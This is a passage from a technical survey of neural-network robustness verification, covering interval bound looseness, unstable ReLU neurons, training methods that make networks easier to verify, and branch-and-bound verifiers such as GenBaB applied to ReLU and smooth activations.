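where |·| makes every entry positive and ε is a vector of allowed changes. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, explain the difference by the order of operations. Multiplying the matrices first lets positive and negative paths from input to output cancel, while taking absolute values first prevents it. With independent, normally distributed weights and n neurons in between, the ratio of the two radii is about 1.25/√n. For n = 100, the interval is eight times too wide, and each further layer of that width makes it about eight times wider again. Mao and colleagues prove that this tightness falls exponentially with depth in linear networks with random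 weights.

*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows that this happens even without ReLU, in layers that only rotate their input. A square with half-width 1, turned by 45 degrees, needs a box of half-width 1.41. Turning that box by another 45 degrees requires a box of half-width 2, although the original square, now turned by 90 degrees, would still fit in a box of half-width 1. After eight such turns, the square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times too wide.

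Xiao and colleagues measured the effect in a three-layer MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1. The table gives the average number of neurons each method treated as unstable.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | 61.1 | 185.3 | 31.7 |
| Intervals with cancellation | 61.1 | 186.0 | 43.4 |
| Plain intervals | 61.1 | 188.4 | 70.0 |

The methods agree in the first layer, where intervals are exact. By the third layer, plain intervals give more than twice the verifier's count. The excess varies between networks, and was only 18% in a classifier trained and tested with ε = 0.3. The verifier's count may also be slightly high, because by default it computes its bounds with linear programs.

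Intervals with cancellation track terms through neurons known to be active, which is why the sum in the small example is exactly 4. Stable neurons in early layers therefore make later bounds tighter. Stably inactive neurons help most, since they output zero and add nothing to the next range. Suppose 100 neurons each have a range of radius 0.5, and the next neuron's weights are all ±0.1. With plain intervals, the next neuron's range has a radius of 5 if all 100 are stably active, but only 0.5 if 90 of them are stably inactive. Zeros with wide margins thus reduce the splits a verifier needs and narrow the ranges in later layers.

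Muthukumar and Sulam use this effect to certify robustness without splitting. They identify the neurons that are sure to stay inactive, delete them from the weight matrices, and then bound how fast the output can change. This typically made the bound two to three times smaller.

Converting a network to ReLU probably doesn't tighten the bounds. Mao and colleagues found that training without interval bounds barely improves tightness, and neither relufication nor the usual sparsity penalties use interval bounds.

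Testing extreme inputs is no substitute for bounds, because a box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to test. In principle, testing them all could prove stability. If each neuron in the network has the same state at every corner, it keeps that state throughout the box. First-layer pre-activations are linear in the input, so inside the box they lie between their corner values. With the first layer's states fixed, second-layer pre-activations are also linear in the input, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

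In *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, Jin and Rinard (2020) use one random pair of opposite corners per training image. They penalise a smoothed version of the *Hamming distance*, the number of neurons whose state differs between two inputs. Agreement at two corners is weak evidence that a deeper neuron keeps the same state between them. For example, the pre-activation ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 is 0.5 at both x = −1 and x = 1, but −0.5 at x = 0. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) also describes cases where the Hamming distance falls as two inputs move further apart.

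### How often neurons switch in practice

No one seems to have published a count of unstable neurons in a relufied language model. The closest evidence for language models is how the set of active neurons changes across samples of text.

In OPT 6.7B, about 3% of the feed-forward neurons are active for a typical token. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half of the neurons had been active at least once by the 150th token of a text. If each neuron were active on a random 3% of tokens, only 1% would still be unused by then, so the model reuses many of the same neurons from token to token. Even so, far fewer neurons stay off throughout a passage than the 97% that are off for a single token. An input region that allows one word to change could contain many different sets of active neurons.

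In the ProSparse models, which activations are zero also varies from token to token. Song and colleagues trained predictors of the zeros, one per layer, on about 400,000 examples of inputs and activations. If the zeros were always in the same places, a fixed list would be enough.

Some neurons seem to be permanently off. In some layers of OPT-66B, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, *Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2023). *Aurora* (2026) describes tests of Rnj-1, an open-weight language model, on code, mathematics and ordinary text. More than 99% of the neurons identified as dead were dead on every dataset, though the tests defined "dead" by activity thresholds rather than exact zeros.

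Dead neurons are the best candidates for stability, but the evidence that they are stable is statistical. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that are zero on all 8,192 tokens of a batch. If the tokens were independent, this would show with 95% confidence only that such a neuron activates on fewer than about one token in 2,700. An input region can also contain points unlike any real text, such as a word's embedding shifted slightly in every coordinate. Some dead neurons become active again as training continues, so an engineer should look for them after fine-tuning.

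For image classifiers, Xiao and colleagues come close to a direct comparison. They replaced every ReLU that was active on fewer than 10% of the training images with zero, and every ReLU that was inactive on fewer than 10% with the identity. In their MNIST classifier, this cut the average number of unstable neurons from 503 to 278 and the average solver time from 11.7 to 6.4 seconds, while test accuracy fell from 98.99% to 98.94%. Nearly half of the unstable neurons therefore probably had the same state on almost all real images, although some of the reduction may instead have come from later neurons, whose ranges narrowed once earlier ReLUs became linear.

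Engineers could therefore use sparsity figures to choose which neurons to prune before verification. A neuron that is rarely active on samples may still be unstable over the input region, but it can often be deleted with little loss of accuracy. The proof then covers the pruned network, so that is the network to deploy.

### What each way of adding zeros should do to margins

Without measurements, the effect of each sparsity method on stability is a matter of inference from how the method works.

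Subtracting a constant b from every pre-activation, as the shifted ReLU does, leaves the weights and therefore r unchanged. Neurons that were already negative move further from zero, while those just above b end up just above zero. The unstable share falls only if fewer pre-activations lie near b than near zero. If the mean pre-activation and r are both 0.5s, 31% of outputs are zero and 34% of neurons are unstable. A shift of 0.5s raises these shares to 50% and 38%, while a shift of 1.78s gives 90% zeros and 18% unstable neurons. Small shifts could therefore make verification harder in models like Llama 7B, where many pre-activations lie just above zero.

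In Percentile Centering, Shvetsov and colleagues choose the shift to produce a preset share of zeros. They also divide by the standard deviation, but this scales z and r equally and so does not affect stability. The negative drift they observed during ordinary training should act like a shift of the mean, but it also changes the weights and so may change r.

The L1 penalty used in ProSparse looks less favourable. It stops acting once a gate's pre-activation is negative, so it doesn't directly push the pre-activation further below zero. It also shrinks positive values, which brings active neurons closer to switching. However, training on tokens that still activate a neuron may push its pre-activation well below zero on other tokens, and training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the up-projection instead, which doesn't change the gate's margin. Penalties that target stability avoid the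 problem by acting on the computed bounds.

The thresholds that Song and colleagues tested give a rough estimate of how many pre-activations are close to zero. A cut-off of 0.03 raised the share of zeros in ProSparse-7B from 88.1% to 91.0%, so about a quarter of the active neurons had pre-activations between 0 and 0.03. Each of the model's gates has 4,096 inputs. If the weights average 0.01 in absolute value, ‖w‖₁ is about 41, and changing every input by less than 0.001 can move a pre-activation by 0.03. Inactive neurons with pre-activations just below zero would add to the unstable share, but their number is unknown.

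A cut-off activation moves the switching point from zero to t, so a neuron is unstable when its pre-activation can cross t. With t = 0.01, this barely changes the margins. A larger t would help only if it fell where pre-activations are sparser.

Researchers could replace much of this guesswork by measuring |z|/‖w‖₁ for each gate in a relufied model. This margin is the largest change per coordinate of the layer's input that is certain not to switch the gate. Calculating it takes one pass over some text and one sum per row of G. Comparing the distribution of margins before and after applying a sparsity method would show whether the extra zeros also make the gates more stable.

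## Training ReLU networks so that fewer neurons need branching

Conversion to ReLU makes stable neurons possible, but neither relufication nor the usual sparsity methods train for them. Other methods do, by penalising large weights, replacing neurons that rarely switch, or penalising neurons whose bounds include zero. In small image classifiers, these methods made exact verification many times faster, while accuracy fell by anywhere from almost nothing to ten points.

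### Sparser weights

Xiao and colleagues combined several of these steps in an MNIST classifier with about 4,800 ReLUs. Each row of the table adds one step to the row above. "Proved" is the share of test images for which the verifier proved that the classifier stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 0.1.

| Training | Test accuracy | Proved | Unstable neurons | Solver time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
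| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + L1 penalty on weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + replacement of rarely switching neurons | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

Xiao and colleagues tested the first network on only 100 images, with a limit of one hour per image for the verifier. The limit for the other networks was two minutes per image. All five networks seemed about equally robust, resisting a strong attack on about 95% of images, but training greatly changed how much the verifier could prove.

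The L1 penalty had the largest effect, reducing the number of unstable neurons by two thirds. It is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, whereas ProSparse penalises the outputs of neurons. The penalty probably works because a first-layer pre-activation can move by at most r = ε‖w‖₁. Scaling a neuron's weights and bias down together would not help, because the pre-activation would shrink in proportion to r, but the L1 penalty also favours a few large weights over many small ones. For example, 784 weights of size 0.02 and 49 weights of size 0.08 have the same Euclidean norm, 0.56, so the pre-activation varies about as much in both cases when the inputs vary independently. With ε = 0.1, r is 1.57 for the 784 weights but 0.39 for the 49.

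Setting every weight below 0.001 to zero barely changed the number of unstable neurons, but it halved the solver time and cut the time to compute bounds and set up the problem from 79 to 19 seconds. Sparse weights leave fewer terms in each linear program, so each case takes less time even if the number of cases stays the same.

Adversarial training also tends to reduce ‖w‖₁. In a linear model, the worst attack changes the output by ε‖w‖₁, so resisting attacks requires a small norm. Language models usually are not trained this way before relufication, so they may start with more unstable neurons than even the first network in the table.

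### Making an observed zero permanent

Testing a sample of inputs cannot prove that a neuron always stays off, but an engineer can edit the network so that it does. In the fourth step, Xiao and colleagues fixed a ReLU at zero if fewer than 10% of training images activated it, and replaced it with the identity if fewer than 10% left it inactive. The verifier then needs no bounds to determine whether these neurons are on or off, because no input can switch them.

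Replacing a ReLU neuron with zero can change the network's output only on inputs that activate the neuron. If the neuron is active on 4% of images, the output stays the same on the other 96%. On the 4%, the next layer's pre-activations change by −ReLU(z)d, where z is the neuron's pre-activation and d is the vector of its outgoing weights. If no training image activates the neuron, the network's outputs on the training set don't change. Replacing a ReLU that is almost always active with the identity can change the output only on the rare inputs where z is negative, because the neuron then outputs z instead of zero.

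Serra and colleagues checked how well such observations hold on new images. In their MNIST classifiers, 32% of neurons had the same state on every training image, as did about 41% in CIFAR-10 classifiers and 42% in CIFAR-100 classifiers. Only about 1% of these neurons changed state on test images. The edited network may still behave differently from the original on inputs an attacker constructs, so a proof covers only the edited version.

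In a converted Llama, editing rarely active gates is more useful than editing rarely inactive ones, because only fixing a gate at zero also removes the product that follows it.

However, the 10% rule would delete too many neurons from very sparse language models. In the converted Falcon 7B, only 6% of activations are nonzero on average. At most 60% of its neurons can therefore be active on at least 10% of tokens, since a larger share would push the average above 6%. The rule would delete the rest, which is at least 40% of the neurons. Different tokens use different neurons, so the deleted ones could together contribute much of the model's output. A much lower threshold would be safer, as would testing the model on rare kinds of text as well as the usual benchmarks.

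### A penalty on unstable bounds

The last step in the table adds a *stability loss* for each neuron, computed from the lower bound l and upper bound u of its pre-activation:

−tanh(1 + l·u)

If both bounds have the same sign, l·u is positive and the loss is close to −1. If they have opposite signs, l·u is negative and the loss rises towards +1 as the range widens. The loss is −1.00 for a neuron with bounds of 4 and 6, −0.24 for bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, and +1.00 for bounds of −3 and 3. Multiplying the signs of the bounds would identify stable neurons more directly, but the gradient of that product is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it.

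Writing the range as a midpoint m plus or minus a radius r shows what the loss encourages:

l·u = (m − r)(m + r) = m² − r²

Training can lower the loss by moving the midpoint of a neuron's range away from zero in either direction or by narrowing the range. An always-active neuron can satisfy the loss as well as an always-inactive one, so training does not need to create zeros. Unlike the penalty in ProSparse, the loss also continues to affect an inactive neuron that could become active.

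The loss has almost no effect on neurons with wide bounds, which are the furthest from stability, because its gradient is proportional to 1 − tanh²(1 + l·u). This factor is 1 for a range from −1 to 1 but less than one millionth for a range from −3 to 3. This may be one reason why the quality of the bounds mattered. With intervals that allow terms to cancel, the loss reduced the number of unstable neurons in every setting. With plain intervals, it left more unstable neurons than training without the loss on MNIST at ε = 0.2 (217 against 198) and ε = 0.3 (179 against 161).

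The next table compares networks without and with the stability loss. All of them include the earlier steps.

| Dataset and radius | Test accuracy | Proved | Unstable neurons | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58% → 94.33% | 278 → 101 | 6.4 → 0.5 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45% → 89.79% | 198 → 108 | 9.4 → 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% | 161 → 102 | 11.8 → 2.8 s |
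| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% | 360 → 234 | 21.8 → 13.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% | 666 → 54 | 82.9 → 22.3 s |

On MNIST, the solver ran 4 to 13 times as fast, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. At ε = 0.1, a larger weight on the loss cut the number of unstable neurons to 16% of what it had been and made the solver 65 times as fast, but accuracy fell by a full point. These speedups exclude the time for computing bounds and setting up the problem. With that time included, the 13-fold speedup at ε = 0.1 becomes about threefold, from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds per image.

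On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the stability loss may not have made the network more robust, even though the verifier proved almost three times as many images robust. Accuracy under attack fell from 31.3% to 26.8%. The network's true robustness is between 20.3% and 22.7% with the loss, but could be anywhere between 7.1% and 31.3% without it, because the verifier ran out of time on about 26% of images. The original network may well have been more robust, but the verifier could not determine this in two minutes per image.

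### Comparing neuron states between inputs

Bounds are expensive to compute during training, and they loosen with depth. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, avoid them by comparing neurons at two inputs. For each training image x, they search the region around it for the image x′ at which the neurons' behaviour differs most. They then train on

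loss = CE − β · [Σ cos(v, v′)/γ − KL]

where CE is the ordinary classification loss, and v and v′ list a layer's pre-activations at x and x′. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The sum runs over the hidden layers, γ gives narrower layers more weight, and the KL term measures how much the class probabilities differ.

The cosine is only a rough substitute for counting switches. If a layer's pre-activations change from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), half of its neurons have switched, but the cosine is still 0.9998. Neurons with pre-activations close to zero contribute least to the cosine but are the most likely to be unstable.

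The method nevertheless produced many stable neurons. The table shows MNIST networks trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and tested against changes of up to 0.2. The smaller network has 0.17 million parameters and the larger one has 1.9 million. Madry and TRADES are two standard forms of adversarial training.

| Training | Smaller: stable | Smaller: proved | Larger: stable | Larger: proved |
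|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 66.1% | 71.3% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| TRADES | 27.7% | 85.6% | 17.2% | 2.3% |
| Stability loss | 20.5% | 71.8% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Behaviour consistency | 68.0% | 91.8% | 68.7% | 46.3% |

Test accuracy was between 98.3% and 99.3% for all eight networks. The smaller TRADES network had far fewer stable neurons than the Madry one but more proved images, so factors other than stability also matter. It also resisted attacks better (96.0% against 88.8%), and no verifier can prove robustness where an attack succeeds.

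Liu and colleagues' poor results for the stability loss are hard to reconcile with those of Xiao and colleagues, whose network appears to have the same architecture as Liu and colleagues' smaller one. At ε = 0.3, Xiao and colleagues had about 98% stable neurons and proved 81% of images, whereas Liu and colleagues' version of the same method had 1.4% stable neurons and proved 3.9%. Even without the stability loss, Xiao and colleagues proved 78%, compared with 47% for behaviour consistency. The most likely explanation is weight sparsity, since Xiao and colleagues used an L1 penalty and removed tiny weights in all the networks they compared. The test images and verifiers also differed, and Xiao and colleagues' networks were 1 to 2 points less accurate. The L1 penalty seems worth trying first because it adds little computation.

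The two approaches also work together. Adding behaviour consistency to the stability loss raised the share of proved images in the larger network at ε = 0.2 from 1.5% to 88.5%, while test accuracy fell by half a point. In the smaller networks, the combination lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

In an experiment closer to conversion, Liu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned copies with each method and compared versions of similar accuracy. At a radius of 2/255, behaviour consistency gave the most images proved robust in each comparison, and up to 80.1% of neurons in the largest model were stable. Fine-tuning can therefore make more neurons stable in a network first trained in the ordinary way, although these networks already used ReLU.

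### Smaller kinks and tighter intervals

Some methods make each unstable neuron less troublesome instead of reducing their number. A *parametric ReLU* keeps a slope a for negative inputs, which it learns during training. For z ≥ 0 it outputs z, and for z < 0 it outputs az. Equivalently,

PReLU(z) = a·z + (1 − a)·ReLU(z)

The first term is linear, so a verifier only has to approximate the second. If a = 0.5, the straight-line enclosure has half the error of an ordinary ReLU's on the same interval, so the verifier can more often finish without splitting the neuron. Splitting at zero still removes the error completely.

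*Verification-friendly Networks*, a 2022 workshop paper, reports that networks with parametric ReLUs had about a tenth of the verification overhead and 30% to 100% fewer timeouts, without lower accuracy. A converted language model would run slower with parametric ReLUs than with ordinary ones, because when the negative-side slope a is not zero, negative pre-activations no longer give zeros that the hardware can skip. An inactive neuron also passes some of its input's variation to later layers, where a ReLU would pass none.

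Lin, Ivanov and colleagues (2022), in *T4V*, reduce the looseness of interval bounds by penalising negative weights. If all the weights in each layer have the same sign, positive and negative paths cannot cancel, and for two linear layers

|W₂W₁| = |W₂| · |W₁|

so the interval is exact. They found large improvements in verification at a small cost in accuracy and robustness, up to a point beyond which the losses became prohibitive. A pretrained network relies on weights of both signs, so this penalty would probably disrupt a conversion more than the others.

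Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Verification*, also train for stability, but with a gentler method called *bias shaping*. Liu and colleagues describe it as changing the biases of unstable neurons during training. If a neuron's input to the ReLU ranges from −0.2 to 1.8, raising its bias by 0.2 makes it always active without changing its weights. This also raises every output that was already positive by 0.2, so the rest of the network has to adapt. Liu and colleagues also mention *linearity grafting*, which replaces unstable neurons with linear ones. This resembles replacing ReLUs that rarely switch, but the neurons are chosen for their instability.

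### Removing stable neurons without changing the function

The methods described so far all change what the network computes. Serra and colleagues instead remove neurons only after proving them stable over all possible inputs, so the smaller network has exactly the same outputs, and anything proved about those outputs also holds for the original.

An engineer can delete any neuron that is always inactive. Always-active neurons are linear, so one is redundant if its output is a linear combination of the others' outputs. For example, if three always-active neurons compute x₁ + x₂ + 3, x₁ − x₂ + 3 and 2x₁ + 6, the third output is the sum of the first two, so the engineer can delete the third neuron and add its outgoing weights to those of the other two. If every neuron in a layer is stable, meaning always active or always inactive, the engineer can merge the layer into the next one.

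How much this saves depends on training. With no L1 penalty on the weights, Serra and colleagues could remove almost nothing. With the strongest penalty that accuracy allowed, they removed about 40% of the connections in MNIST classifiers and up to 56% in CIFAR-10 classifiers. A moderate penalty improved accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, and they could also shrink 14 of those 17 networks.

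This kind of compression reduces verification work by less than the percentage of neurons it removes, because those neurons are stable in every query and a verifier with tight bounds would not have split them anyway. The main gain is proving stability once instead of in every query. The proof needs a mixed-integer solver, and Serra and colleagues stopped at networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800, where many runs reached the three-hour limit.

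### Adding unstable neurons on purpose

Training for stability also changes a network's weights, accuracy and robustness, so it cannot show how much of the speed-up comes from stability itself. Li and Nguyen (2025) test the effect of stability more cleanly in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*. Their tool, ReluSplitter, makes stable neurons unstable without changing the network's function.

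It uses the fact that, for any number τ,

z = ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) + τ

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z ranges from 3 to 7, so the neuron is always active. With τ = 4.5, the inputs to the two new ReLUs range from −1.5 to 2.5 and from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. A third neuron combines their outputs to recover z. As a control, Li and Nguyen built networks with the same number of extra neurons but no extra instability.

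On 41 MNIST queries that had been easy, four verifiers took on average 6 to 13 times as long with the destabilised networks as with the originals, but only 0.8 to 1.6 times as long with the control networks. The slowdown therefore comes from the unstable neurons, not the larger network. It varied widely between queries. For α,β-CROWN, the average was 12.6 times the original time but the median was only 1.1 times, because many queries were so easy that start-up took most of the time. Some of the harder queries became intractable. Li and Nguyen reran 55 queries that had timed out on destabilised convolutional and residual networks, and solved only 7 of them within a 20-minute limit.

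The added neurons are not quite typical because the two ReLUs in each pair have opposite states except at the switching point. Only two of their four combinations occur, so a verifier that recognised such pairs could avoid much of the extra work. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition that was made with ReluSplitter, so verifier developers have a reason to look for this kind of structure.

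### Using these penalties in a conversion

Xiao et al. and Liu et al. started with ReLU networks, while Mirzadeh et al. and Song et al. did not penalise unstable neurons in their relufication experiments. So none of them tested whether a single round of fine-tuning can both convert a smooth network to ReLU and make its neurons stable.

An engineer could swap GELU for ReLU, fine-tune until accuracy recovers, and then add the L1 penalty and the stability loss. There is good reason to expect this to work for small classifiers. Xiao and colleagues added the stability loss only in the last 20% of training on CIFAR-10, and doing the same on MNIST made no significant difference to the results. Comparing this network with one fine-tuned for equally long without the two added terms would show how they affect accuracy.

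Stability training would still leave some queries unresolved. For another benchmark in the 2026 competition, Kaulen used six image classifiers that had undergone certified training. α,β-CROWN failed to resolve 2,994 of 60,000 queries within 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of one CIFAR-10 network had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%, up from 83.5%), but timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3% and certified accuracy fell from 66.0% to 60.3%.

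Language models pose a further problem. Bounds that start at the input have to pass through attention, normalisation and dozens of layers, and they could become so wide that the stability loss has almost no gradient. A local version would avoid this by placing a small box around the input to each feed-forward layer. Interval bounds are exact there, and for a gate with pre-activation z the loss becomes

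−tanh(1 + z² − ε²‖w‖₁²)

which needs only the pre-activation and one sum over the gate's weights. Minimising it would increase the margin |z|/‖w‖₁ on the training text. It would not guarantee stability for a region defined at the model's input, because earlier layers could turn a small change there into one that leaves the box.

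## Exact verifiers on ReLU networks and on smooth networks

The claim that ReLU networks are easier to verify can mean that a verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer, that it settles more queries within the time limit, or that it can handle larger networks. Only the first follows from ReLU being piecewise linear. The other two also depend on the verification software, how the network was trained and the input region. No published experiment seems to separate the effects of these factors from the effect of the activation function.

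### Certainty of an answer

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) point out in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* that branch-and-bound is guaranteed to reach an answer only for piecewise linear activations. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) count max-pooling and, after training, batch normalisation as piecewise linear too, but not sigmoid or tanh.

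Proofs usually end long before the verifier has split every neuron. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), Ren, Zhang and colleagues recorded the search trees that the verifier α,β-CROWN built for five small ReLU image classifiers. The typical tree had between 163 and 2,535 subproblems, depending on the classifier. A tree of 2,535 subproblems has 1,268 leaves, not many more than the 1,024 cases that ten ReLUs can produce. Most branches must have ended because the computed bound became positive, which can happen just as well with a curved activation.

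The guarantee matters for queries that hold or fail by a very small margin. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites results by Wurm showing that exact verification is ∃ℝ-hard for several activations, including ELU and arctan. It is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is probably harder than any problem in NP. But the paper proves that a "robust" version of the problem is NP-complete for GELU, sigmoid and tanh, the same class as for ReLU.

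Wurm's results also cover any activation that matches a nonlinear polynomial on some interval. A gated ReLU layer with equal gate and up-projection weights computes the square of a ReLU, which is quadratic for positive inputs. Converting SiLU to ReLU inside a gated layer therefore does not put exact verification in NP, unless NP = ∃ℝ.

Real verifiers also fail to meet their theoretical guarantees because of bugs and rounding. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 58 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from nnenum, although its method is complete for ReLU networks. They counted one from the winner, α,β-CROWN.

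### How GenBaB splits a curve

GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles smooth functions, bounds each curve between two straight lines. It propagates these lines back through the layers to the input to get a lower bound on the quantity to be proved positive. For a GELU whose input range includes zero, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve and the lower line is a tangent. The verifier adjusts the tangent point to improve the final bound.

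For a pre-activation that ranges from −1 to 3, the table gives the smallest total area between the lines, the measure GenBaB uses to choose splitting points.

| Split at | Area for GELU | Area for ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| 1 (the midpoint) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Splitting GELU near 0.3 works best for this range and removes 86% of the area. The curve is fairly flat to the left of that point and almost straight to the right. The midpoint is a poor choice because the left half, from −1 to 1, still contains most of the bend.

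Shi and colleagues compute the best points for ranges between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01. This took 82 seconds for GELU and is needed only once per model. During the search, GenBaB looks up the nearest stored range and uses the midpoint if the table has no valid entry. The table for products takes up 800 MB, compared with 4 MB, even with a coarser step of 0.1, because products have two inputs.

The verifier must also choose which neuron to split, and recomputing the full bound for every candidate would take too long. In its first pass, GenBaB stores a pair of linear bounds for each neuron in terms of the network's input. To score a candidate, it updates the lines that bound that neuron's activation and substitutes the stored bounds for the earlier layers. This estimate skips the layer-by-layer calculation but still accounts for how the neuron depends on the input, which an older heuristic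 designed for ReLU ignores.

Shi and colleagues tested the two ideas separately. On a GELU network with four layers of 100 neurons, branch-and-bound with the older heuristic and midpoint splits proved 64 of 100 queries. The new heuristic raised this to 74, and adding the better splitting points raised it to 82. On a sine network of the same size, the heuristic raised the count from 9 to 56, and the splitting points added 4 more. But on a GELU network with 500 neurons per layer, the heuristic lowered the count from 39 to 36, and the splitting points brought it back to 39.

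GenBaB never makes a GELU linear, but it can still prove a property once the error falls below the property's margin. If the margin is 0.1 and the enclosures cause an error of 0.8, halving every relevant range twice cuts the error to about 0.05, which is enough.

### Wide ranges and narrow ranges

For a wide range like the one in the table, GELU behaves much like ReLU, and one good split removes most of the error. A rough calculation shows why a narrow range is different.

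If 1,000 neurons have pre-activations spread evenly from −5 to 5, and each pre-activation can move by 0.1 in either direction, 20 of the neurons are unstable with ReLU. For each unstable neuron, the largest gap between the curve and the line joining its ends is 0.033 on average, and these gaps add up to 0.67. With GELU, no gap exceeds 0.004, but hundreds of neurons contribute and the sum is 0.76. The two networks are therefore about equally hard to bound before any splitting.

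The difference appears when the verifier splits neurons. Splitting the 20 unstable ReLUs removes all of the error, whereas splitting any 20 GELUs removes less than a tenth of it. ReLU would then suit branch-and-bound more because its error is concentrated in a few neurons than because its total error is smaller.

The advantage shrinks when many ReLUs are unstable. Ferrari and colleagues explain that branch-and-bound works well on smaller networks with few unstable neurons, but each split is less effective in networks that are larger or not trained to be easy to verify. Their verifier limits the number of splits by bounding several ReLUs together, which captures dependencies that separate bounds miss.

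### What GenBaB has proved

Shi and colleagues' main tests used image classifiers adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Each pixel could change by up to 1/255, and the verifier had 300 seconds per query. The table shows how many of 100 queries α,β-CROWN proved, first without branching and then with GenBaB.

| Activation | 4 layers of 100 neurons | 4 layers of 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 16 → 24 |
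| Tanh | 25 → 49 | Not tested |
| Sine | 4 → 60 | 4 → 22 |
| GELU | 44 → 82 | 27 → 39 |

These counts do not rank the activations by difficulty, because Shi and colleagues first removed, for each network, the images that a simple bounding method could already prove and those that an attack could break. If GELU had made most images easy, the remaining hundred would still be the hard cases that the simple method could not prove. The filter also explains why two earlier methods, CROWN and PRIMA, proved none of these queries where Shi and colleagues ran them.

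For a fairer comparison with older tools, they used existing MNIST networks and the first 100 test images without removing easy cases.

| Method | Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | Sigmoid, convolutional | Tanh, 6 × 100 | Tanh, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMA | 53 | 51 | 61 | 30 |
| VeriNet | 65 | Not run | 31 | Not run |
| α,β-CROWN, no branching | 62 | 84 | 65 | 69 |
| GenBaB | 71 | 92 | 65 | 75 |
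| Images no attack could break | 93 | 97 | 94 | 98 |

GenBaB did at least as well as each of these tools, but branching added nothing on the fully connected tanh network. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds for this network were too loose, possibly because it had not been trained for robustness. Better bounds often helped more than branching. On the convolutional sigmoid network, for example, α,β-CROWN without branching verified 33 more images than PRIMA, and branching added another 8.

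The gains on other architectures were uneven. On a GELU residual network with six layers, branching raised the number of proved queries from 24 to 74. On LSTMs, recurrent networks that multiply sigmoid and tanh outputs, it proved 2 to 5 more queries per model.

### Comparisons between activations

A fair test would change only the activation and keep the architecture, data, training, input regions and verifier the same. Each published comparison fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

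The ERAN team designed a benchmark for *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) to compare ReLU with sigmoid. Both networks were trained on MNIST in the ordinary way and had 200 neurons per layer. But the ReLU network had eight hidden layers and the sigmoid network six, and the allowed change per pixel was also larger for ReLU, at 0.015 instead of 0.012. If a verifier settled fewer of the ReLU queries, the cause could therefore be the greater depth or the larger input region rather than the activation function.

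*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) compares ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks trained for the same control tasks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The networks serve as control barrier functions, which define a set of safe states that a controlled system can stay inside. The safe regions had similar volumes, and the clearest difference was in verification, where ReLU did best. However, the paper used its own verifier for the ReLU networks and the general-purpose solvers dReal and Z3 for the smooth ones.

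In the spacecraft task, the verifier proved the ReLU version safe within four hours, while the tanh version violated the safety condition. The result is weak evidence about solver speed because the condition held for only one of the two networks.

Changing only the verifier can greatly change the results. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) reports that one verifier, Marabou, settled 100, 97 or 40 of the same 100 queries on a LeakyReLU network with five layers of 100 neurons, depending on how it computed its bounds. The comparison by Fan and colleagues has the same weakness, because one tool verified the ReLU controllers and a different tool failed on the tanh ones.

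The networks of Shi and colleagues have matching sizes and data and were run through the same verifier, but their training rates differed and each had its own set of filtered images. Shi and colleagues also left out a ReLU version of the four-layer networks, which would have been the most useful case for conversion. Their one plain ReLU network had a different architecture and 1,000 queries, of which α,β-CROWN proved 46.2%, so that figure can't be meaningfully compared with the 82 for GELU.

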